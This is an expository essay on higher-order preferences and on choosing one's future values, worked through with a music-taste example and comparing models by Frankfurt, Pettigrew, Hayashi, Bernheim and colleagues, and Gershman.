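If a second-order preference overrules a first-order one because it is of a higher order, a third-order preference should overrule both. In Pettigrew's example, a fan of *The X Factor* wishes he preferred Handel but hates this wish as snobbish. If we stop at the second order, he should try to acquire the taste for Handel. If we go on to the third, he should accept the tastes he has. A fourth-order wish might again favor acquiring the taste for Handel.

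Suppose the listener in the music example has the same wish, and so also gives a bonus of 2 to being at peace with simple tastes.

| What the listener could be | Music | Bonus for the tastes of c | Bonus for being at peace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassed, in s | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| At peace, still liking simple music | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| A lover of quartets, in c | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The best option is to lose the embarrassment and keep the taste. If being at peace were worth only 0.5, that option would total 6.5, and the listener should take the lessons. The lessons are also best if the listener can't lose the embarrassment. So when the listener can say how much each wish matters, we can compare the wishes directly, whether they are first-order or second-order.

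The regress is a problem for people who can't say this, or who think that higher orders have authority whatever their strength. Frankfurt accepts that the series of orders has no theoretical limit, and says that going up it obsessively would be destructive. But he thinks a person can end it non-arbitrarily by making a decisive commitment, which "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a man may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

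Watson calls this arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider desires of a higher order. If the commitment itself settles the matter, he adds, it is unclear why it has to be about a desire. The listener could commit directly to a course of action, such as taking lessons, without ever forming a view about which of their desires should take priority.

Frankfurt's best answer is that a decisive person has no remaining conflict, so they may have no reason to question their desires further. This is plausible, but it only helps people whose higher-order desires agree. On this view, a listener who wants the new taste without reservation should take the lessons, but one who also despises that wish has no answer until they make up their mind. Frankfurt says that someone whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition, and that in severe cases the conflict can stop them from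 acting or leave them a bystander to their own actions.

### Stopping at a level, or waiting for agreement

The simplest way to end the regress is to choose in advance which order of values decides. If the first order decides, the listener stays in s, and if the second decides, they move to c. If the third decides, the listener who wants to be at peace with simple tastes stays in s and tries to stop minding them.

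This is easy to apply, since few people have any preferences above the third order, but it lacks a reason for choosing one level over another. Someone who accepts Lewis's account of valuing could defend stopping at the second order by saying that a third-order desire concerns what to value, not what is valuable. That may be a sensible way to use the word "value", but it doesn't show that the listener would be wrong to follow their third-order wish. Using the highest order that the agent happens to have wouldn't help either, because the listener's decision could then reverse whenever they formed a desire of a still higher order.

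A different rule requires first-order and second-order values to agree. Pettigrew treats a clash between them as a kind of incoherence, and compares it to believing that the temperature is below 15°C while disbelieving that it is below 30°C. A person who notices this can give up either attitude or revise both. The listener could likewise learn to love quartets, stop wishing to, or compromise by acquiring a modest taste for complex music and being satisfied with that. Pettigrew finds no principled reason to favour changing the first-order values.

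Pettigrew considers the idea that reflection improves values, which would give higher-order attitudes some authority. Reflection can expose mistakes. If the listener prefers ballads to marches, marches to waltzes and waltzes to ballads, thinking about it may lead them to change one of these preferences. Their liking for simple music contains no such mistake. Pettigrew asks whether, when someone's values are already rational, we should judge the improvement by the old values or the new ones.

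The comparison with the temperature may be too strict, though. The two attitudes to the temperature can't both be correct, but a person can enjoy cake and wish they enjoyed it less without being confused. The listener may not have to restore agreement unless the conflict makes them miserable or stops them from deciding.

Agreement is also indecisive as a stopping rule. If the listener may change their tastes only when all the levels favour it, they stay in s, because their first-order values weigh against the change. If the levels need only agree in the end, a contented listener in s and a contented listener in c both satisfy the rule. (Whether there is always some state in which the listener would approve of their own values is the mathematical question about fixed points.) Some ways of reaching agreement are also clearly bad. For example, a hypnotist could make the listener love advertising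 jingles and approve of loving them.

### Keeping every level open

Another response to the regress is to do without a top level. The listener can doubt the wish, their way of judging wishes, and so on, and can let what they learn at any level change their views at the others. No level automatically overrules the others.

Suppose the listener isn't sure whether the wish for the tastes of c deserves its full bonus of 5 or no bonus. If q is the probability they give to the full bonus, moving is worth 2 + 5q, which exceeds the 6 they get from staying when q is above 0.8. At first they are fairly sure of the wish and put q at 0.9, so moving is worth 6.5. Then they notice that their embarrassment disappears whenever their sophisticated friends are away. They lower q to 0.6, which reduces the value of moving to 5, so they stay.

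They might also doubt whether that was a good reason to lower q. If they think 0.9 and 0.6 are equally likely to be the right figure, they should use 0.75, which makes moving worth 5.75, so they still stay. They can average over doubts about that calculation in the same way. So the listener can have doubts at any number of levels and still have one value of q to act on now, though further reflection may change it.

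However, averaging is itself a rule, and the listener may doubt that too. A procedure for revising everything still has to rely on something it isn't revising at the time. The best reply is that it can rely on much weaker assumptions than "the second order wins", just as computer hardware places few limits on the programs people write for it. A more practical difficulty is that people have little basis for judgment at the higher levels. Most of us can say whether a wish seems snobbish, but would find it much harder to say whether our way of detecting snobbery is a good one.

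It is also unclear what q is a probability *of*. The listener can be unsure whether the concert starts at eight because there is a fact about when it starts. They can be unsure whether a wish "deserves" a bonus only if there is something for them to be right or wrong about.

### What an ideal listener would want

One candidate is what the listener would want under ideal conditions, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. This works well for ordinary mistakes. If the listener wants the tastes of c because they believe that quartets cure insomnia, learning the truth will remove the wish. But a listener who knows all about both kinds of music can still be torn between enjoying one and wanting to love the other, because they can't work out how to weigh the two from facts about the music.

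It is also unclear what being fully informed would involve. The listener may need years of lessons to find out what a quartet is like for someone who loves it, and the lessons may produce the love. If they spend those years with folk singers instead, they may come out more attached to simple music than ever. Either course would teach them something true, and afterwards they would probably say that it had opened their ears. Their later approval therefore can't tell us whether they learned to hear what was there or simply got used to it. (Whether a later self's approval should count in its own right is a separate question.)

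The listener's present attitudes may not settle which conditions are ideal, because those attitudes may also conflict. A listener who is embarrassed by liking folk songs but hates snobbery can imagine an ideal self who has outgrown either the songs or the embarrassment. Choosing one of these ideal selves assumes an answer to the original dispute. And letting attitudes about ideal conditions overrule the liking for simple music again gives higher-order attitudes a priority that nobody has justified.

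Letting the ideal self choose the conditions would be circular, because we need the conditions to say who the ideal self is. If we required only that the ideal self approve of the process that produced it, both the quartet lover and the folk enthusiast could pass, since the first may be grateful for the lessons and the second for the years with the singers.

A defender of ideal conditions can still hope that most reasonable versions of those conditions will lead to the same values. If the listener would end up wanting the tastes of c after almost any course of reflection, they have a good reason to take the lessons. Even partial agreement can rule out some options. In the original ranking of pairs, s and c both gave their lowest scores to living with quartets but having no taste for them, and to having the taste but no quartets. The listener can safely avoid both, whichever value state they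 trust more.

### A choice that nothing further settles

If different ways of reflecting still lead to different answers, the listener may have to choose with no further way to tell which answer is right. They can decide how much becoming a lover of quartets matters to them, and deciding this helps make it matter that much. They are then partly setting the bonus b as well as discovering it.

This applies when the listener has no settled way of trading the songs against the wish. In that case, neither moving nor staying would be a mistake. It doesn't apply to a listener who already knows that the taste is worth 5 to them, because they should move.

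Before choosing who to be, a person should correct their factual mistakes, resolve any circular preferences and discard the options they would reject on any reasonable way of reflecting. These steps address the worry that people could justify anything by calling it a choice about who to be. The person isn't indifferent between the options that remain, because they have reasons on both sides and will give up something they care about whichever way they choose.

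Frankfurt's decisive commitment makes more sense if we read it as a choice of this kind. The listener commits to the new taste rather than discovering that the wish had authority all along. Watson's charge of arbitrariness is then partly right, because the listener could have committed to simple music instead. But Watson himself holds that people can question some of their values only from the standpoint of their other values, and can't step back from all of them at once. When the listener asks whether to trust the wish, they have to rely on other values, such as honesty about what they enjoy or a willingness to learn difficult things. If these conflict, forming a preference of a still higher order only adds one more thing to weigh.

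## How to model an agent that chooses its later values

So far the listener has mostly faced a single choice between s and c. Real tastes tend to change over years, and what someone listens to this year affects what they will enjoy next year. Economists call preferences endogenous when the agent's own choices and circumstances shape them. To model an agent with such preferences, we have to decide how its present self evaluates its later selves.

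### Keeping tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker answered that the later selves have the same values. In their account, people use records, time and skill to produce music appreciation, and they enjoy the appreciation rather than the records themselves. Listening also builds the skill. An untrained listener gets a utility of 6 from a life of songs and would get only 2 from a life of quartets, but with enough training they would get 9 from the quartets. A single, unchanging utility function over appreciation produces all three numbers, so the listener should take lessons if they would give up less than 3 units of utility to do so.

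As the listener's skill grows, each hour of quartets produces more appreciation, so they listen more. To others, they seem to have acquired a new taste. Later models of habit, such as Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction (1988), put past consumption directly into the utility function. The value of a quartet tonight then depends on how many the listener has already heard, but the function stays the same.

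This approach has more trouble with people who don't want to enjoy something. Someone might refuse to try slot machines because they suspect they would come to love them. If tastes are fixed, future enjoyment is a reason to try, and only something like lost money or time could explain the refusal. Yet the person might still refuse if the machines were free and they had plenty of time. People also try to change each other's values. *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law* (2021) gives the examples of parents, teachers, and states that educate their citizens to be loyal. Some of this may be training in skills, but a state that wants loyal citizens presumably wants them to value their country more, not just to get better at enjoying it.

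### Ranking one's successors

*Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice* (Hayashi, 2024) starts with the puzzle from the music example, in which a person wants a taste that her present values count against. Hayashi explains this by saying that the person cares about her later self's welfare and judges that her later self will be happier with the taste. Models with one fixed utility function can't represent this judgement or the everyday idea that some preferences are hard to acquire.

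In Hayashi's model, time runs in periods from 0 to some last period T. In the last period, a value state is just a ranking of things to consume. In the period before, the agent ranks triples, each made up of

- what it consumes now
- its life from the next period on
- the values it gives to its next self.

A value state in that period is a ranking of such triples, and so on back to period 0. Pivato needed infinitely many levels because his value states rank each other. Hayashi's construction ends because each self ranks only the values of later selves, and the last self has no successor.

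Hayashi assumes two axioms. Under the first, what the agent consumes now doesn't affect how it ranks pairs of later life and later values. If the listener would rather become a quartet lover with a life of quartets than stay as they are, they must prefer this whether they play a song or a quartet tonight, so habit can't explain the preference.

The second axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the present self to rank later lives exactly as the next self will, once we fix what the agent consumes now and the values its next self will have. If the listener will have the tastes of c, they must already agree that quartets would be the better life for that later self.

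From these axioms Hayashi proves that the agent's utility has the form

U = W(c, φ(U′))

Here c is current consumption (not the value state c), U′ is the next self's utility for its own life, and W combines the present with the future. The function φ rescales the next self's utility before the present self uses it, and can differ for each pair of present and later value states. The first axiom lets the agent score later lives and later values without knowing what it is consuming now. The second ensures that this score ranks lives in the same order as U′ when the later values are fixed. The score is therefore an increasing transformation of U′ for those values, and φ is that transformation.

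The listener's ranking of pairs fits this form. In s they gave 7 to loving quartets and hearing them, and 1 to loving quartets and hearing only songs. Someone in c gives these 9 and 1. The rescaling φ(U′) = 0.25 + 0.75U′ turns 9 into 7 and leaves 1 unchanged. If φ leaves the utilities of a later self in s unchanged, staying is worth 6 and the listener moves. They would stay if φ turned the 9 into a 5 instead. Because φ is increasing, the present self can give the later self's welfare more or less weight, but can't prefer that the later self be worse off by its own values.

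Hayashi compares an agent that chooses its later values to a parent who cares about a child's happiness and also shapes the child's personality. The present self accepts the later self's judgement about how to live, but decides which later self there will be and how much its welfare counts.

Dynamic consistency is a strong assumption. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues violate it, because a realistic listener in s would want their later self to play songs even if that self loved quartets. The additive bonus violates it too, since it made (c, simple) the best pair. Hayashi's theorem describes agents that defer to their later selves, so it doesn't show that the realistic agents were wrong to keep their values.

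We can use the model to work out how much an agent would give up to acquire a taste. Suppose a taste for quartets adds 0.5 to the listener's utility in every later month, and each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If φ makes no change, the taste is worth 0.45 + 0.405 + ..., or 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. The listener should give up other goods worth up to 4.5 this month to get it. In this application Hayashi treats taste as a kind of capital, and habit affects what is feasible. If listening to quartets now makes the taste easier to acquire, the listener has another reason to listen.

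Without φ, however, the calculation looks just like Stigler and Becker's. An investment today raises enjoyment later, and we could equally call what the listener acquires a skill. Hayashi's model differs from theirs in practice only when the present self might not count the later self's enjoyment at face value.

### What a more patient self is worth

Hayashi's other application is to patience. An agent with discount factor θ values its life at

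U = u(c) + θU′

where u(c) is utility in the current period. This assumes that φ is the identity, meaning that it leaves every number unchanged. A more patient agent has a higher θ.

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 in every period and its discount factor θ is 0.8. It values its life at 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If it could give all its later selves a discount factor of 0.9, the next self would value its own life at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The present self would still discount that value by 0.8, so it would value its life at 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 9 − 5 = 4 units of present utility to make its later selves more patient.

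But the agent's life hasn't improved. It gets 1 unit of utility in every period either way, which is still worth 5 at its present discount factor. The extra 4 units come from the patient self adding up the same stream with larger weights, and the identity function leaves that total unchanged. If φ instead halved the patient self's utility, the present self would count the 10 as 5 and value its life at 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 again. Halving it is reasonable if the agent cares about average utility per period, which is 1 for both kinds of later self.

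The gain, like the recommendation of the weighted sum, depends on where we put the zero. If we subtract 2 from the utility of every period, the steady utility is −1, so the agent's life is worth −5 if it stays impatient and −1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −9 if its later selves become patient. In the same circumstances, the agent would now give up as much as 4 units of utility to avoid becoming patient.

Hayashi uses the identity "for simplicity" and doesn't argue that it is correct. An agent might really count its patient self's 10 as 10 of its own, and then it would pay the 4 units. But the calculation gives it no reason to see things that way. (Choices alone can't separate φ from the scale of U′, which is a problem of measurement.)

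Patience can even be harmful by the agent's present values, because a patient self saves too much. A self with a discount factor of 0.9 will give up 1 unit in the current period for 1.2 units in the next, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The impatient self, with a discount factor of 0.8, would have wanted it to refuse, because 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. More patience would benefit someone who already wants to save but can't stick to a plan, but that benefit passes the current-values test and doesn't depend on φ.

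Hayashi reports an earlier result that people who start with enough patience and wealth invest in more patience, so they save more, which leads them to invest in still more patience. People who start with too little of both become less patient and poorer. This is a possible explanation of inequality. However, the upward spiral requires that people find patience worth investing in, which depends on how they value their later selves' welfare.

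In another model, by Hayashi and Norio Takeoka, the agent wants new tastes but is tempted to keep the old ones. That seems closer to the listener who wants to book lessons but keeps putting it off.

### Giving weight to present and later values

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues drop the assumption that the present self defers to the later one. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person evaluates the future partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have. A trait called "mindset flexibility" sets the balance between the two.

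Let λ be the weight on present values and 1 − λ the weight on later values, so that a flexible person has a low λ. If the listener moves to c, the present values give their life a 2 and the later values give it a 9. Moving scores

λ × 2 + (1 − λ) × 9 = 9 − 7λ

Staying scores 6 whatever λ is, because the listener's values then do not change. Moving scores 9 − 7λ, so the listener moves if λ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. For example, moving scores 6.9 at λ = 0.3 and 5.5 at λ = 0.5.

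At the two extremes we get agents from Everitt and colleagues. With λ = 0 the listener judges each future by the values they will have then, like the hedonistic agent. With λ = 1 they use only present values, like the realistic agent. Most people are presumably somewhere in between. (Whether λ *ought* to have a certain value is a separate question.)

The formula resembles the weighted sum of value states, but it uses c differently. The weighted sum also applied c to the life in which the listener stayed with simple music, and that life scored 1 under c. This formula doesn't apply c to that life, because the listener would not have the tastes of c in it.

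We can also compare the formula with Hayashi's second axiom. The listener in s scores loving quartets but hearing only songs at 6λ + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1 + 5λ. This is less than 9 − 7λ, the score for loving quartets and hearing them, if λ is below 2/3. So a listener with a λ of 0.5 wouldn't choose to become a quartet lover, but would want to hear quartets if they did become one. If λ is above 2/3, the listener would want to stop their later self from hearing the music it loved.

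The λ model assigns no value to having a taste for its own sake. The listener adopts c's tastes only because c would enjoy quartets so much. If the listener also valued having those tastes for their own sake, we could add a bonus for having them. A bonus of 1, for example, raises the threshold for λ from 3/7 to 4/7.

### When people hold on and when they switch

Later selves can change their worldview again, and the present self may disapprove of what they do. Bernheim and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium, in which each self makes the best choice it can given how later selves will respond. Their online appendix (2020) contains the proofs.

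The model allows mixed worldviews, such as one that is half s and half c, but a proof shows that in the simplest case nobody stays in one. Suppose the listener is going to play quartets, which score 5.5 under the half-and-half worldview and 9 under c. Moving all the way to c raises the score under the listener's later values and leaves the score under their present values unchanged, since the music is the same. The same argument favours moving all the way to s for a listener who is going to play songs. The listener therefore moves straight to s or c and stays there.

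A small difference in the starting worldview can decide whether a listener settles on s or c. With λ at 0.5, a listener who starts at 95% s and 5% c will settle on s, but one who starts at 90% s and 10% c will settle on c. The dividing line is at about 92% s.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently inflexible person, meaning one with a high enough λ, will keep their worldview as long as no other worldview is at least as positive about the way of life they now prefer. For example, the listener would adopt a worldview that gave simple music an 8 at any λ below 1, because playing the same songs is no loss by their present values. As with patience, this gain requires no change in the world, and it depends on how valid the comparison between the 8 and the 6 is.

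People may adopt a new worldview gradually if it would make them happier whatever they do. Suppose that c gives songs a 7 instead of a 1, so that it rates both songs and quartets higher than s does. Let λ be 0.4, and let each year count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Moving straight to c scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2 a year. The listener in s would rather have c's tastes and keep playing songs, but someone in c will choose quartets. So they first adopt a mixture that is one third s, which is just enough to keep them playing songs. The mixture gives songs a score of about 6.67, so the year scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 6.67 = 6.4.

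The original listener would be happy to stop there, because 6.4 a year is better than 6.2. But the mixed listener judges the options differently and moves on to c the following year. In a version of the model where people can also choose how flexible they will be later, Bernheim and colleagues find that someone in this position who plans a partial change will make their next self as inflexible as possible, because an inflexible self will take longer to complete the change.

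Foresight can also stop a change from starting. Suppose that λ is still 0.4, that c is again the original version, which gives simple music a 1, and that there is a third value state, e, with a taste for experimental music. Experimental music gets 13 from e, 4 from c and −6 from s. Moving from s to c scores 6.2, which beats the 6 for staying in s. Once in c, moving to e scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 13 = 9.4, which beats the 9 for staying in c. But from s, a life in e scores only 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 13 = 5.4. A naive listener, who expects to stop at c, will move to c and then to e. A listener who foresees the second move will stay in s, because one year at 6.2 doesn't make up for all the later ones at 5.4. Bernheim and colleagues prove a similar result, in which a person keeps at least part of an old worldview for an arbitrarily long time if that worldview assigns a low enough value to the final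 way of life.

Even naive people don't cycle between worldviews in this model. They switch only to a worldview that gives its own preferred way of life a higher score than the last one gave its own, so with a finite number of options they eventually stop. In the example, the scores rise from 6 to 9 to 13. The restless listener's repeated moves between s and c can't occur here, because that listener had preferences about value states, which first-order utilities leave out.

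A temporary ban can have a permanent effect. A listener in s with a λ of 0.5 would normally stay there. If songs become unavailable for a year and the listener waits with their tastes unchanged, they get 2 that year and 6 every year afterwards. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, this averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. Moving to c scores 5.5 every year, so they wait. If the ban lasts two years, waiting averages only 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 6 = 5.24, so they move to c at once and no longer want songs when they come back. Adopting a small share of c while waiting helps slightly, but changes neither answer. A tax or subsidy large enough to determine what people do has the same effect. If the ban has some chance of ending each year, people may give up their old worldview in stages.

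Bernheim and colleagues also apply the theory to risk. If changing one's worldview lowers utility by a fixed amount, people will keep their worldview after a small gain or loss but change it after a large one. They should then be less risk-averse about gambles with only large stakes than about gambles with only small ones. This difference shrinks as they put more weight on their present worldview.

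These predictions are fairly specific, and the one about bans could in principle be tested. But someone who stays with quartets after a ban may simply have learned how to listen to them, as Stigler and Becker would say. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know whether people who expect a longer ban give up their old tastes sooner, before they have had time to learn any skill.

### An agent that picks its own rewards

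*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) asks how a learning agent could choose its own goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, and the designer normally decides what counts as a reward. Gershman's agent instead picks its own goal. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so picking a goal amounts to picking a reward function.

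The agent needs a standard for picking goals, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own state. Choosing the goal with the highest expected reward would be a poor standard, since the agent would pick the nearest achievable goal again and again. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents had much the same problem.

Gershman instead proposes that the agent maximise its expected prediction error, or roughly how much better than expected things will go. While pursuing a goal, the agent keeps an estimate V̂ of how much reward to expect from each situation. The prediction error at a step is

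δ = R + γ × V̂(next situation) − V̂(current situation)

where R is the reward and γ discounts later rewards. If we add up the discounted errors from now on, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves

expected total error = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent will actually get on average, and V̂ is its estimate at the start. The derivation assumes that the estimates are bounded and stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the agent adds up the errors.

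Suppose the listener correctly expects a 6 from songs. They expect a 2 from quartets, but would get a 9 if they took up quartets as a goal. Songs score 6 − 6 = 0 and quartets score 9 − 2 = 7, so the listener takes up quartets. After they learn to expect the 9, quartets score 0 as well, and they look for something new, perhaps opera. Gershman also suggests a compromise that weights V by α and the expected error by 1 − α. With α at 0.5, familiar quartets score 4.5 and familiar songs score 3, so the listener would return to quartets if nothing new came along.

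One difficulty is that the agent doesn't know V. If it knew that quartets would bring a 9, it would already expect a 9, and there would be no surprise to look forward to. It therefore needs a separate way to predict which goals it underestimates. Gershman recognises this and mentions an existing algorithm that learns to estimate the expected errors of different actions.

The formula V − V̂ is the main mathematical result. Gershman also argues informally that the proposal meets five criteria for a good subjective function. The agent should pursue a wide range of goals, move efficiently from one to the next, and reuse computations it already performs. It should also have difficulty deceiving itself, and its choices shouldn't depend much on how the designer describes its situation. Gershman argues briefly for the first four and asserts the last without argument.

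According to the argument about self-deception, an agent that made everything rewarding would soon come to expect this, and its prediction errors would fall to zero. But it would enjoy large positive errors until its estimates caught up. Under the compromise, some of the attraction would also last. If perpetual bliss is worth 10 and α is 0.5, it still scores 5 after the agent has got used to it. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and so in how prone they are to this kind of self-deception.

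The agent chooses its goals but not its subjective function. Gershman notes that we could describe any such agent as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function by including its goals in the description of its situation. Stigler and Becker could say the same of the listener. Gershman separates the two levels partly because planning is easier once the goal is fixed. But the agent may then persist with a bad goal, as people often do.

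Gershman reports no simulations or new experiments, and leaves open how well the method would work with a very large number of possible goals. The evidence comes from earlier studies, including one in which researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and some that children had to jump for. Most of the four- and five-year-olds told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. This suggests that children set their own goals and pursue them sensibly, but they might have jumped because jumping is fun, not because they expected to do better than they had predicted.

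Some of the other evidence is weak because the theory could be made to fit almost any result. People at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid being tested, which the theory explains by assuming that they are too optimistic and expect bad surprises. Pigeons will accept half as much food to see a light that tells them whether food is coming, which the theory explains by assuming that they are too pessimistic. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure what people expect from several goals and then predict which one they will take up next.

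## Whether present or future values should judge a change

Hayashi's φ and Bernheim and colleagues' λ describe how much weight people give to the values they will have later, but not how much weight those values deserve. Moving to c lowers the value of the listener's life from 6 to 2 by their present values, but the new life would be worth 9 by the values they would have afterwards. A bonus for having the taste wouldn't determine which number to use, so suppose the listener doesn't want the taste for its own sake.

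### Using only present values

The simplest answer is that people should always judge a change by their current values. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs defends this view, and he accepts that if someone's later self will want the opposite of what they want now, they should stop that self from getting it. One reason to agree is that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends, and a person deciding whether to change doesn't yet have the ends they would have afterward.

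Judging by present values works well for temptation. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who would like to take five minutes off work to look at social media, but would rather not log on at all than stay on for thirty. They know that once they log on they will want the full thirty minutes, and that their old preference will return when they log off. By their present values, they should install an app that cuts them off after five minutes, or not log on if the app costs too much. It would be odd to object that this is unfair to their later self, who will want to keep scrolling.

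Judging by present values also seems right in the case of Fernando, in Pettigrew's book. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision later. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money. Most people would probably think it is permissible for him to accept.

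People who judge a change by their present values may keep values they would do well to leave behind. Suppose someone has grown up in an oppressive society and come to approve of it. By their present values, they should avoid anything that might change their mind, such as a few years in a freer country. Some decision theorists have proposed that people choose the plan that best satisfies their present preferences and then follow it exactly. Pettigrew objects that a plan covering a whole life would permanently bind a person to the preferences they had when they made it.

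Isaacs could reply that many people's present values already include keeping an open mind, but this reply doesn't apply to someone who is proud of never changing their mind.

### Using the values one will have at the time

In some cases it seems obvious that later preferences should decide. Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday which to bring on Friday, he should ask for the chocolate. He compares this to knowing that £10 buys more than $10 today but will buy less than $10 on Friday. In both cases he values the same thing on both days, the pleasure of eating or purchasing power, and only the means of getting it changes.

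The Unchanging Utility Solution extends this to every change of values. Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police, would have one constant value, something like getting what she endorses. To score a life, we add up how much each moment gives her of what she endorses at that moment. The listener should then move to c, because 9 is more than 6.

Chinara's case is a counterexample. She is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she will care a great deal about having finished a novel and very little about having half of one. Once she has finished, she will stop caring. She will therefore never have a finished novel while she wants one, so by this method the project is worth almost nothing. Yet it seems reasonable to spend years working towards something one values throughout those years.

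We could repair the method by letting Chinara's self at each moment rate her whole life, including the finished book. Pettigrew doesn't object to this version, since it amounts to his own view with equal weights for every self. But it gives up the original idea, because a self's opinion now counts even about things that happen after that self is gone.

Aneri's case is also a problem for the original method, which implies that she should join the police for a very slightly better fit, however much her character changes along the way. This seems too hasty, because if a person would drop any value as soon as another was easier to satisfy, it is hard to see in what sense they ever held it.

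People often appeal to their later values by telling themselves "I'll be glad I did it". This can be a good way to get out for a run. But Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

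In his view, such reasoning compares the wrong numbers. Someone with the tastes of c gives 9 to the complex-music life and only 1 to the simple one, so the listener can be sure of being glad they moved. But if they stay, they won't have those tastes, and the simple-music life will be worth 6 to them, so the relevant comparison is between 9 and 6. Deborah would presumably love either child, so her later values give her little reason to prefer either option, while her present values strongly favour waiting.

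### Looking for the right values

Under the One True Utility Solution, there is no need to choose between selves as such, only between their estimates of the correct values.

Effie, who is twenty, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks the true value of an army career is equally likely to be 9 or 1, so she rates it at 5. By thirty, she will be 90% sure of one of these values and will rate the career at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these two ratings are equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her present rating. Her present rating already takes into account what she expects to learn.

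Fernando expects his opinion to shift in a known direction, from charity towards his children. If he thinks the shift will be mere drift, he has no reason to defer to his later opinion. Similarly, someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may expect to believe in ten minutes that they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. Fernando's partner, Franklin, by contrast, prefers health charities to educational ones, expects to prefer educational ones when he retires, and thinks both preferences are reasonable. He can treat his later opinion like that of a well-informed colleague who disagrees with him. He might keep his current view, defer to the later one, or settle somewhere in between, depending on how reliable he thinks the later opinion is.

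There is a way to approach every case, but it requires strong assumptions. There would have to be facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and whether studying physics is better than playing in a band. These facts would also have to include *how much* better, because expected utility depends on the sizes of the differences. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively worse than others (the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger), but he doesn't believe that there are facts of this kind about every career and hobby.

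### Taking an average of one's selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the whole group, as a chief executive does for a company.

He supports this with an argument about fairness. Suppose that I have to make a decision for a group. I ask the others what they believe, revise my own beliefs in the light of their answers, and act on the result. Nobody can say that I ignored their interests, because we were all trying to find out the truth. But if I ask what they value and then go by my own values alone, they do have a complaint. He concludes that the present self should use its own beliefs and an average of everyone's utilities. The value of an act a is

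V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s, supposing a) × the sum, over all selves i, of αᵢ(s) × Uᵢ(a & s)

where a state s now includes which values the person has at each time. Uᵢ(a & s) is the utility that self i assigns to the world as it is in that state, and αᵢ(s) is the weight of that self. The weights in each state add up to 1.

Suppose the listener's future self has weight f, and their past and present selves, who all have the tastes of s, share the remaining weight. Staying scores 6, because every self then rates the simple-music life at 6. Moving scores 2 + 7f, by the same arithmetic as in the λ model with f in place of 1 − λ. The listener should therefore move if f is greater than 4/7. But f is the weight the listener ought to use, which may differ from the weight they do use.

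In one version of Aneri's case, she rates police work at 2 now and would rate it at 18 once she had settled in, while conservation work stays at 6. She should join the police if her future self has more than (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4 of the weight. If she would instead come to rate police work at 6.5, only slightly above conservation work, her future self would need more than 4/4.5, or about 89%, of the weight. The average can therefore follow Aneri's present values in cases where the Unchanging Utility Solution overrides them.

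### Why an average?

There are other ways to combine numbers, such as taking the median. Pettigrew argues for averages on the principle that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it has to be. Suppose one self rates the simple and complex lives at 6 and 2, and another rates them at 1 and 9. If we plot the ratings as points on a graph, a compromise of 0 and 3 is about 6.1 units from each self's ratings. The average of the two selves' ratings, 3.5 and 5.5, is about 4.3 units from each, so both selves should prefer it.

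A theorem extends this to any number of selves and options. Any compromise that isn't a weighted average can be replaced by one that is closer to every self, but replacing a weighted average always moves the compromise further from at least one self.

The result depends on using ordinary geometrical distance. He defends this choice with five conditions that a measure of distance should meet. One is that adding an option on which two people agree doesn't change how far apart they are. Another is that if two people rank a pair of options in the same order, and one then swaps his or her own ratings of the two options, they move further apart.

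Even if we accept all this, it doesn't help much with the listener. An average that gives all the weight to the present self is still a weighted average, and so is one that gives it all to the future self. The theorem is therefore compatible with both views the proposal was meant to improve on, and the verdict on the listener's case depends entirely on the weights.

### How much weight each self should get

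The most obvious choice is to weight each year of the listener's life equally. Suppose they have had the tastes of s for thirty years. If they would live another fifty with the tastes of c, the later years get 50/80 of the weight, which is more than 4/7, so they should move. If they had only thirty years left, the later years would get half the weight, so they should stay. It seems reasonable that a taste is more worth acquiring early in life.

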